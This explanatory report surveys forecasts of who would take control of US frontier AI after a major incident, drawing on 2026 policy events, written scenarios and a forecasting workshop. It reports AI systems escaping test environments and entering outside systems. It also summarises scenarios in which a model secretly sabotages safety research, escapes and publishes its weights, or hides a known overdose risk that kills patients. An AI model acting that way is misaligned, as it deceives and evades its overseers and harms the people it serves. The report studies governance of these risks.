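# Forecasts of who takes control of frontier AI after a major AI incident

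## What counts as taking control of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines a frontier model as one that matches or beats the best systems of its day, so older models drop out as better ones arrive. In the United States the developers are private companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead. A major AI incident is an event in which AI causes or nearly causes harm grave enough to force a decision by national leaders. Such an incident could take some decisions away from the developers. Forecasters, lawyers and designers of crisis exercises disagree about who would get those decisions, partly because "control" covers several powers that different parties could hold.

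### An invented attack on the grid

Suppose that in January 2027 a group of hackers opens accounts with an American AI company, bypasses the safeguards on its newest model (a "jailbreak"), and uses the model to break into the control software of several electricity operators. Six million people lose power for four days in freezing weather, and some of them die. This case is invented, but US officials do fear that attackers will use models that find software flaws against hospitals, financial institutions and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

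On the first day of a major AI incident, several officials could each cite a document to claim the lead. Many of the claims would rest on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within Homeland Security, directs the defense of civilian federal networks and helps local utilities get security tools. The Treasury secretary works with both agencies on a clearinghouse for software flaws and their fixes, and the attorney general prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The president named no one in the order to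 lead the response to an incident. He also gave no role to the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out.

Newer bodies would also be involved. Gold Eagle, a coalition that grew out of the June order, brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Pentagon with private infrastructure operators, Verdict reports. In October President Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. One of its vice chairs, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build the system through which AI companies report hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the company might call him first. The Commerce Department,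 which used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models offline, could try that again. The company could also act before any of them by closing the hackers' accounts or switching the model off for everyone.

These claimants want different things. Commerce would want to control the model's availability, the NSA might want the model itself, and the Treasury would mostly want the vulnerabilities patched.

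### The powers that make up control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats "nationalization" as a term that hides as much as it explains, and divides the matter into custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. A slightly finer division gives six powers:

- Ownership: the right to appoint the directors, sell the company and keep its profits. Nationalization in the strict sense is the transfer of a company, or of its AI project, to government ownership.
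- Custody of the weights: possession of the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, whatever its developer wants.
- Authority over training: the power to start a training run, and to stop one.
- Release authority: the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available, including the power to withdraw it.
- Access for the state's own use: the ability of government agencies to run a model for intelligence, defense or administration, and a say over the terms.
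- Access to computing power: the power to allocate chips, data centers and the electricity they need.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. The government had gained authority over the models' release, but Anthropic still owned them and kept the weights on its servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, adds that an order covering only the weights would not have affected ordinary users, who send queries over the internet and never receive the weights. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the fault.

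A government's use of a model can also change without a change in the company's ownership. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the general public. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued over terms of use, but not over ownership of the company. Anthropic refused to support mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

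Which power matters most depends on the emergency. In the grid attack, release authority matters a great deal on the first night, because withdrawing the model stops the hackers from using it. If they had stolen the weights or used an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), withdrawing the model would not stop them, because no official or company could shut off their copy.

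A forecast that covers only government ownership of laboratories can miss most of a transfer of control. A government that can veto releases and has assured access for its own agencies already has most of what a security service would want, and it avoids the fights over compensation, liability and constitutional rights that The Cairo Review expects a takeover to bring. There is still a case for treating ownership as the power that counts, because an owner can replace the management and exercise most of the other powers at once, without needing a new legal basis for each demand.

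### Who holds each power in December 2026

Private investors own the leading American developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported plans in September for more private investment, through a share sale that could value Anthropic above $2 trillion and at least $30 billion in new funding for OpenAI. The companies hold the weights of their closed models, partly on computers supplied by cloud providers such as Amazon, and decide when to start and stop training. In a White House accord of September 29, six companies promised to monitor their models during training and to submit to outside audits, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Authority over releases is disputed. The companies formally hold it, and the June order offers them a voluntary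 way to give the government access up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. However, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before a wider release. Officials now also approve the lists of partners who get early access, according to people interviewed by CNBC and cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), though the White House calls participation voluntary. The NSA and the Pentagon have access to frontier models for their own work, largely through agreements with the companies. Cloud and chip companies own the computing power, and the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips.

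The government has strong practical control over releases, but its legal basis is weak. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without plausible backing in a statute. Outsiders can't easily check how the arrangement works, because the White House has kept the testing framework it finalized in August from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The plan would also exempt one class of open models altogether, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. A report from the Super Intelligence Force will determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to Ruberry (2026)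 in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days from mid-October to produce it, so an incident in January would come before the report is due.

### The outcomes

Seven outcomes cover most of what forecasters and scenario writers expect. What separates them is who has the last word when the parties disagree.

| Outcome | Who has the last word | What it could look like after the grid attack |
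|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | The president, close aides or a White House task force | Companies clear each major release with the White House |
| Military or intelligence agencies | The Pentagon, the NSA or a similar body | Officers guard the weights, and the strongest models run only on classified networks |
| Civilian agency | A regulator, existing or new | Companies apply for permission to release under written rules |
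| National champion | One company that the state designates and supports | Government contracts, chips and electricity go to a single developer |
| Government-led consortium | The state, coordinating two or more laboratories | Rival companies pool researchers and computers in a joint project |
| Private control under closer regulation | The companies, under new legal duties | Audits and incident reports become compulsory, but no official can veto a release |
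| Dispersal | More hands than before | Users turn to open-weight models that no single government or company can withdraw |

The agency that sends an order may not control the decision, so the sender alone doesn't determine which row applies. Commerce, a civilian agency, sent the June order, but the White House defended the ban as a last resort, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. If Commerce could not have refused the White House, the episode belongs in the first row. The Super Intelligence Force is equally hard to classify. An intelligence director chairs it and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator, helps lead it, but the president created it and chose its leaders.

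The answer also depends on the time period a question covers. The government lifted the June ban after several weeks. Because of that episode, a forecaster would have to answer yes if asked whether officials would ever take release authority from a company, but might well answer differently if asked who would hold that authority a year later.

Nationalization can accompany several of these outcomes, and so can soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control over privately owned AI companies through many separate measures. The Cairo Review expects this control to grow in stages. The government would first learn what the companies are doing through reporting and model evaluations. It would then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later bring the companies into classified development and give them priority for hardware and power. Outright seizure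 would become a serious option only if those measures fell short, or after a crisis. Government ownership can also be partial. Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading companies, and a small stake need not give the government any say over releases.

### Types of incident

The grid attack is a misuse attack, in which people use an AI system to do harm. In a misalignment accident, an AI system does harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and its users. The severe form is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct the system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress summarizes, uses the somewhat wider categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction may be a plain error that involves no misaligned aim. Systemic risks such as mass unemployment build up over years and may never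 produce a single event for leaders to respond to.

Some events, such as the announcement of an alarming capability or a near miss, can force decisions before anyone suffers serious harm. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos's hacking skills led to the June executive order. Among near misses, Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. An event of any type is a warning shot if it falls short of catastrophe and shows that a larger danger is real.

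A real event may fit more than one of these types. If the hackers had asked the model only to map the grid's network, and it had then tripped the breakers unprompted, the blackout would be part misuse and part misalignment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a plan for bringing technical experts into government during emergencies, gives example crises in defense, cyber and weapons of mass destruction, and warns that real crises may fit none of these categories.

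Control can also shift without an incident such as an attack or accident. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the US government toward tighter control: a model that crosses a recognized capability threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A transfer of control that follows an incident may therefore have happened anyway, so the incident's effect is only the difference from what would have happened without it.

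### Attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident and having that finding officially accepted. For the grid attack, investigators would have to establish which model the hackers used and who directed it. Fault could then fall on the hackers, on a foreign government behind them, on the developer for weak safeguards or on the utilities for leaving known flaws unpatched. Each finding would help a different claimant. A finding that a foreign government was involved would strengthen the case for military and intelligence control, while a finding against the developer would help those who want a regulator with a veto. The developer would probably hold much of the evidence in its own usage records, which would give it an early advantage and everyone else a reason to be suspicious.

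Officials may not wait for agreement about an incident before they act. In June, according to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the Fable jailbreak made a working cyber weapon possible. Anthropic said it exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department acted before that dispute was resolved. The pressure to act first would be much greater after a lethal attack, and the agency that acted first would have a stake in the official finding.

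### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on who would take control. The real episodes of 2026 show what one administration did under pressure, though in cases far milder than a deadly blackout. Past disasters in other industries show which institutions American leaders built afterward. Legal analysis can establish which officials could act and how quickly, but it is little help in predicting whether they would want to. Crisis exercises show how people reason when the cause is uncertain and time is short, but without the consequences of a real decision. Probability estimates quantify what forecasters and traders believe, but they depend heavily on how the question defines control. Written scenarios trace how one decision could lead to the next, but they may be unlikely even when they are convincing.

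## Written scenarios and who ends up in charge in each

The most detailed scenarios about control of frontier AI assume that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within a few years. A government that believed this might take control of the AI companies even if nothing went wrong. The incidents in these scenarios may therefore matter less than they seem to. Readers can check this by removing each incident and asking whether control would still have passed to someone else.

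### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, an influential chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He expects several developments to lead to it, rather than a single incident. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close, and at some point a model would frighten them, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on its own. Another shock could be the exposure of Chinese spies inside the leading companies, which Aschenbrenner thinks is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger. That would put the blame on China and on the companies' weak security.

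He compares the speed of the change to early 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than 10% of GDP. For the muddle beforehand, he points to the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research at first, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

The government would take control mostly through contracts and money. Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The state would gain custody of the model weights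 and authority over training, while private shareholders might keep their stakes. He points out that this is unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess an assembled one. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on officials deciding that superintelligence will determine military power and that only a merged national project can handle it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts the premises about computing power, AGI and military importance but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. Aschenbrenner's best argument for state involvement is that he doubts a private company could protect its weights from Chinese intelligence without help from American agencies. That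 justifies vetting staff and guarding buildings, but it doesn't justify a merger, because each company could have its own guards. His case for a merger has to rest on the race with China, in which pooling chips and deciding jointly when to slow down would be very valuable.

Even so, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes.

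### AI 2027: a theft, a leak and a merger

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The government's control over the company grows in several steps, which have different causes.

In the scenario AI 2027, the Pentagon quietly begins contracting OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, for cyber work, data analysis and research in late 2026. In February 2027 the company shows officials a model called Agent-2, whose hacking ability impresses them. Someone mentions nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers warn that this could disrupt its valuable work, and he only adds security requirements to the contract. China then steals the model's weights. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team. Over the next few months it also wiretaps employees and requires security clearances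 for people who work on the models. Because officials blame China for the theft, they guard OpenBrain more closely and leave its managers in place.

The second incident is blamed on OpenBrain itself. In September 2027 the company's safety researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging their work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already uneasy about job losses and about so much power in one private company, expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, who manage the company together. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. Congress issues subpoenas but gains no control of the company. According to an earlier note in the story, the executive branch is the only real check on OpenBrain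 because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided, too deferential to the president or too poorly informed.

In *AI 2027*, the White House and OpenBrain, an AI company, start to rule jointly through a committee, before any merger. The story splits into two endings when the committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it and the AI eventually kills all humans, so no institution stays in charge for long. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, then later shuts it down and returns to a weaker model. OpenBrain loses its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as a result.

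The merger happens only after this, when the president uses the Defense Production Act against the five largest trailing American companies. The 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He effectively shuts down the companies' AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee now has five to ten technology executives, some from the absorbed rivals, and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve changes to the document that governs the AI's behavior. The result is somewhere between a national champion and a government-led consortium.

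The merger works only because the rivals cooperate. According to a note in the scenario, resistance from their chief executives would make it a "huge political and legal nightmare". In the story, the executives accept token payments and seats in the new structure, and nobody sues. An executive who expected to lose the race might take that deal. The investors' reasons for accepting it are less clear, given what the leading companies are now worth.

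### Four deaths in intensive care

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by a researcher working with Kokotajlo's team, changes one of the main assumptions of the earlier scenario by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. China again steals OpenBrain's weights early in 2027, and the White House again adds military and intelligence staff to security teams, now at all three companies.

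The first deaths come that spring. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update software for its automated medication dispensers. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code faster, and some weeks later extra doses kill four intensive-care patients. The company's researchers find from the model's logs that it had identified the risk of an overdose and did not tell the engineers. The model was still optimizing for speed, which training had rewarded, and had no plan to hurt anyone.

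In one scenario, NeuroMorph itself takes the model off the market. The White House assigns more federal personnel to oversight positions at every AGI company. Congress passes a bill that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, copies of their model weights for national security evaluations. Congress also authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. The companies still decide what to train and what to release.

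One commenter on the scenario thought that four deaths would make the news for a day, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 accidental deaths to change policy this much. Four deaths do seem a small cause for such large protests, although in the story, anger over unemployment builds for months first. The bill is easier to believe because Congress had already debated it for a long time, so the deaths only had to tip the vote.

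The larger transfers of control come in the autumn, after someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge on their own initiative. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. The results are ambiguous, but the White House concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to stop running it. Then US intelligence learns that China has pulled ahead. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and a new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders makes every decision that matters to national security. Close allies later get limited votes on the committee. Control also spreads abroad, because Agent-4 has escaped and published its own weights, and more than a dozen countries start to use it.

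In this scenario, the leading company loses its chips to a rival because the rival's model looked safer in tests, whereas in *AI 2027* the leading company receives everyone else's chips. Who ends up in charge depends on the president's hasty judgment, based on disputed evidence, about which company's AI to trust.

### Control without a takeover

Researchers who described soft nationalization in 2024 thought a new Manhattan Project unlikely. A government takeover would be extremely expensive and invite years of litigation, because the frontier AI industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and several of the companies involved were worth over $1 trillion each. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition put the country ahead. Most importantly, the government could probably get what it wanted by cheaper means.

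They listed thirteen groups of such tools, each ranging from mild to severe. Officials could place permanent liaisons inside AI companies, as the nuclear regulator does with resident inspectors at power plants. They could require approval for large training runs, restrict who may buy access to a model, or appoint directors, as they did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The list also includes a joint management committee like those the United States used in the First World War. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is the same kind of committee. The two accounts differ less on the tools than on whether the government would stop after using a few of them.

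None of their three illustrations involves an attack or an accident. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia use enormous salaries to hire away top American researchers. In the second, set in 2029, American intelligence finds that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms, and the US government pulls AI companies closer to the defense industry. Only the third, set in 2035, includes outright nationalization. A biotech startup discovers that its AI technique makes it easy to design viruses aimed at particular ethnic groups, and the government takes over the startup and restricts similar research everywhere else.

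This account holds only if partial measures are enough. The reasons against a takeover are mostly about its drawbacks, and a government that feared for the country's survival might accept almost any drawback. The argument is strongest for the early years, when officials are worried about hacking and China but do not yet expect superintelligence.

The Cairo Review makes a similar forecast in 2026, with government measures coming in three stages: visibility, conditional permission and operational integration. Seizure is reserved for failure or a crisis. In the second stage, companies may have to verify users' identities or keep certain model weights private. By the third, the government directs part of the companies' capacity and the military depends on them. The likely end point resembles the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis.

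The essay's four triggers could push Washington toward the third stage or past it:

- Capability threshold: a model finds unknown software flaws, for example, or makes biological engineering much easier. The effect is stronger if the developer itself admits that general release would be unsafe.
- Loss of visibility: officials learn of an advance too late or can't evaluate it independently.
- Military dependence: the state demands guaranteed access and the right to override the company.
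- Geopolitical shock: besides a Chinese breakthrough, this could be a large loophole in offshore computing, or proof that a rival has joined frontier models to its military in a threatening way.

None of the four requires anyone to be hurt. The Cairo Review treats a catastrophic cyber or biological incident separately, as one of several exceptional conditions for outright nationalization. An attack that killed people could therefore let the government skip the stages rather than just move through them faster.

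The essay also gives a role to cloud providers, which most scenarios leave in the background. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to the suspected jailbreak that led to the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. If a few cloud providers host the frontier models and can monitor their use, they may help decide when a problem becomes a matter for the government.

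### Control that nobody announces

The government might also gain control before it does anything outsiders could see. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company. They say that their superiors would like to follow the work, that the visit is unofficial, and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress and the president out of it. The request is polite but carries an implied threat of prosecution under broad laws on exporting technology with military uses. The officials stay informed and have a little influence over the work, and the government takes formal control only when AGI looks close.

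This process needs only a few people in the military or another agency who take AGI seriously, and companies that would rather comply than go to court. No incident starts it, and nobody is blamed. The legal part of the argument is weak because its author has no expertise in law and relied partly on chatbot answers. But a threat can work without being tested in court, because a company that complies never finds out whether it would have won.

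There are signs of something similar in 2026. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation before major launches, whatever the formal rules say. Unlike the imagined visits, this informal pressure accompanies an official program, since the White House has publicly invited companies to cooperate.

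### The accounts side by side

*AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's scenario each take two rows, because control moves more than once and for different reasons.

| Account | Trigger | Who gets the blame | Instrument | Who gains which power | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Growing agreement that AGI is near, plus a frightening demonstration or exposed spying | China, and companies with weak security | Contracts, a joint venture, a "voluntary" merger, money from Congress | The government gains custody of weights and authority over training | Officials conclude that only a national project will do |
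| *AI 2027*, up to the vote | Stolen weights, then a leaked misalignment finding | China, then OpenBrain | Changes to a Pentagon contract | Security staff guard the weights; a joint committee manages the company | The committee's 6–4 vote |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A vanishing lead over China | Nobody in particular | Defense Production Act | The president, officials and executives jointly control half the world's AI computing power | Rival companies agree not to sue |
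| AI Futures Project, after the deaths | Four hospital patients die | NeuroMorph and its model | Federal appointments and an act of Congress | Overseers enter the companies; the Department of Energy gets weights to test | Anger is strong enough to pass a stalled bill |
| AI Futures Project, after China pulls ahead | A superior Chinese model | OpenBrain, already under suspicion | Defense Production Act | A joint committee decides security matters; Elaris gets its rival's chips | The president chooses which company to trust |
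| Soft nationalization (2024) | Rising worries about national security | Often a foreign rival | Many separate rules, contracts and appointments | Agencies gain particular powers; owners keep the companies | Partial measures prove sufficient |
| The Cairo Review | Any of four triggers | Depends on the trigger | Reporting, then permission, then integration | Agencies gain access and a say over releases; ownership stays private | Earlier stages fail, or a crisis intervenes |
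| *Whether governments will control AGI* | Security officials start to take AGI seriously | Nobody | Quiet visits backed by legal threats | Agencies gain information and influence | Companies comply without a fight |

### What the incidents change

Aschenbrenner's project would probably still happen without the frightening demonstration, but later. He treats the project as inevitable and only its timing as uncertain. Officials would pursue it because they believe superintelligence will decide the military balance, and a demonstration is one of several things that could convince them of that.

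The incidents have more effect in *AI 2027*. The theft puts intelligence officers inside the company, and the leak creates the committee. The merger comes from a plan that officials draw up in August 2027, two months before the leak, to hand rivals' data centers to OpenBrain if China threatens America's lead. The leak contributes indirectly by leading to the slowdown in which OpenBrain loses its lead. But the race ending has the same leak and no merger, so misalignment alone is not enough to cause one. A Chinese breakthrough could also have led to the merger without any misalignment.

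The AI Futures Project's scenario follows the same pattern. The deaths lead to overseers and testing, and China's progress leads the president to consolidate the whole industry. That progress depends partly on a second theft of weights, which Washington never detects, so official attribution of the incident plays no part in the largest transfer of control in the story. Elaris receives the chips because of the test results, so evidence of misalignment does affect who benefits.

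All this suggests that a limited incident is likely to bring inspectors and new conditions, and that a merger or takeover also requires a belief that the stakes of falling behind are high. The evidence is thin, however, because the two most detailed scenarios are not independent. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were heavily involved in both. The second scenario's author tried other endings and was surprised to end up with one so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He did not know whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

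None of these scenarios describes the aftermath of a deadly misuse attack like the invented one on the electricity grid. Their incidents are mostly thefts, alarming capabilities and misaligned models. Robotwave's *Code Isn't a Coup*, an investor's essay from June 2026, argues that the natural response to a rogue AI is to control the model and perhaps own its weights, but that governments should respond to human misuse by controlling who gets access and monitoring suppliers of computing power and synthetic DNA. If that is right, scenarios about rogue AI would overstate how far a misuse attack pushes a government toward running the companies.

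### Predictions and later events

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared *Situational Awareness* with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the predictions he examined about technology and infrastructure had come true, had some support or were on track. The political predictions had done much worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project, and it had loosened export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right. But the AI progress he expected to lead to the project has largely happened, and as of December 2026 the leading companies are still separate and privately owned. This counts against the idea that advances in AI capability are enough on their own to bring about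 a government takeover.

*AI 2027* predicted a milder change, and that part of its forecast looks more accurate. *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that announced the scenario, says the government "wakes up" in early 2027, perhaps because of AI's value in cyberwarfare, and pushes companies into a relationship like that of defense contractors. AI's hacking ability got Washington's attention months earlier than predicted, with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the executive order in June.

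The scenario was less accurate about which power would shift first. Its government worries about theft and hardly interferes with releases. In July 2027, OpenBrain publicly releases a model that outside testers have found extremely dangerous, on the grounds that it resists jailbreaks. In reality, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of a suspected jailbreak, and authority over releases became the main dispute. None of the earlier scenarios centered on a fight over release.

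The soft-nationalization account fits 2026 well because the companies are still privately owned while government influence is growing through contracts, testing and pressure over launches. But almost any measure short of seizure would fit it too, so it gives little help in predicting which measure comes next. The Cairo Review had an easier task because it was describing events that had already begun. It did predict that the June dispute would strengthen the case for a formal review process, clearer authority and mandatory reporting. The White House has since finalized a testing framework and put a task force official in charge of building a reporting system, but the companies' commitments are still voluntary.

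In June 2026 Trump said he was considering government stakes in the largest AI companies, with the proceeds going to the public as dividends, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50% federal ownership, according to Robotwave. The soft-nationalization researchers had included government stakes in their list. Neither proposal was a response to an AI attack or accident. Robotwave overstates the case when it credits both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* with having predicted nationalization. Aschenbrenner wrote that his project need not involve literal nationalization, and in *AI 2027* the president decides against it.

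### How much weight a story can bear

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and expose a step that a vaguer forecast would hide, such as the rivals' consent to the merger, but it can't show how likely that sequence is. Suppose that the slowdown ending needs five things to happen in order: officials detect the theft, someone leaks the memo, the White House creates a committee, the committee votes to slow down, and the rivals agree to merge. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, a generous figure invented for this example, the whole sequence would have a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and each added detail would lower that chance even as it made the story more vivid.

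*AI 2027* has the most advanced AI arriving earlier than its writers' own median estimates, which ranged from 2028 to 2035 when it came out. They found the second ending, with the merger and the enlarged committee, harder to write because they were trying to steer it to a good outcome, so who ends up in charge there partly reflects what would have to go right. Kokotajlo thought the hospital scenario a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happen in the crisis exercises his team runs. Its author chose a final branch in which a treaty holds, partly because that was easier to model than a world war.

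His team has since set out the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan has the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly and openly, and that it lists concentrated power in countries and companies among the dangers of moving fast. The plan is a recommendation and does not address what governments would do after an incident.

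An outcome can also be likely even if each path to it is unlikely. A joint committee of officials and executives could result from a theft, a blackout, a war over Taiwan or an ordinary contract negotiation. To estimate its likelihood, a forecaster would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes to it, including those nobody has written down.

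## Probability estimates from forecasters and markets

Several groups have estimated the chance that the US government takes control of AI, and their figures range from 13% to 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as control. None of them asked who would be in charge after a major AI incident, so any estimate of that has to come from forecasts about other questions.

### The 2025 workshop

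The most careful of these estimates comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), a study by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 26 people to a three-hour online workshop, and eleven came: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Between them, the experts had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA, an intelligence research agency, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

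The participants forecast who would build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at work on algorithms and model designs. In principle, a randomized test could identify such a system. Some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, others for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the research without knowing which team produced it. The researchers chose this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could soon lead to systems with decisive military value.

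Participants estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build AIR-10, assuming that it would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. To count as the leader, the government must decide whether and when development starts and stops, acquire the finished model, and be free to deploy its own copy. It does not need to own the company.

The workshop used a method called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", which does not require the group to agree. Each participant first made a forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Participants then read one another's pseudonymous answers, studied data on past technologies and debated with the help of a facilitator from the RAND Corporation. The researchers averaged the participants' final forecasts.

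The average was 34%. The forecasters were lower, at 28%, and the policy experts higher, at 40%. Participants also gave ranges, which averaged 11% to 61%. Each participant was 90% sure that a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would land inside the range, so its width shows how far they thought better information could move them. They divided the 34% among five forms of project:

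| Form of project | What happens | Probability | Share of the 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | 41% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily signs a contract to build the system | 9% | 26% |
| Government lab | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | 12% |
| Nationalization | A project starts at one company and finishes at a government laboratory | 4% | 12% |
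| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% | 9% |

The two most coercive forms, nationalization and compulsion, make up only 7 of the 34 percentage points. The single contractor is the listed form closest to a national champion. The remaining 66% covers every future in which the government does not lead, whether regulation is light or very tight.

Over three hours of evidence and argument, eight of the eleven participants raised their overall forecast because of the historical data, but most changes were small. First forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (R² = 0.9). That figure would also be high if everyone had moved up by the same amount, so it mainly shows that the people who started high stayed high relative to the others. The participants did not become more certain either. Their ranges averaged 48.9 percentage points wide at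 the start and 50.1 at the end. The two people with the lowest final forecasts widened their ranges, one from 2–16% to 0–35% and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

Only eleven people took part, so replacing one or two of them could have moved the average by several points. The researchers got broadly similar results when they combined the answers in three other ways, but this doesn't make up for the small sample. There is also little evidence that such methods work over a decade. Good forecasters have been more accurate than subject experts on questions about the next year, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney could find only two studies that support the accuracy of Delphi, the older method behind IDEA, over longer periods.

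### The reluctance to pick a winner

Four participants said they expected a consortium because several companies are close to building AIR-10 and the government would not want to "pick a winner" among them. They thought it would prefer to use expertise from across the industry. Two participants made the same argument against a single contractor.

The argument for a consortium over a single contractor is partly practical and partly political. One participant answered the practical part by saying that the chosen contractor could hire the best people from its rivals. The political problem would remain, because the losing companies would still have investors, employees and allies in Congress. A consortium may also cost the government less, because it might need only coordination, whereas Congress would have to fund a large contract.

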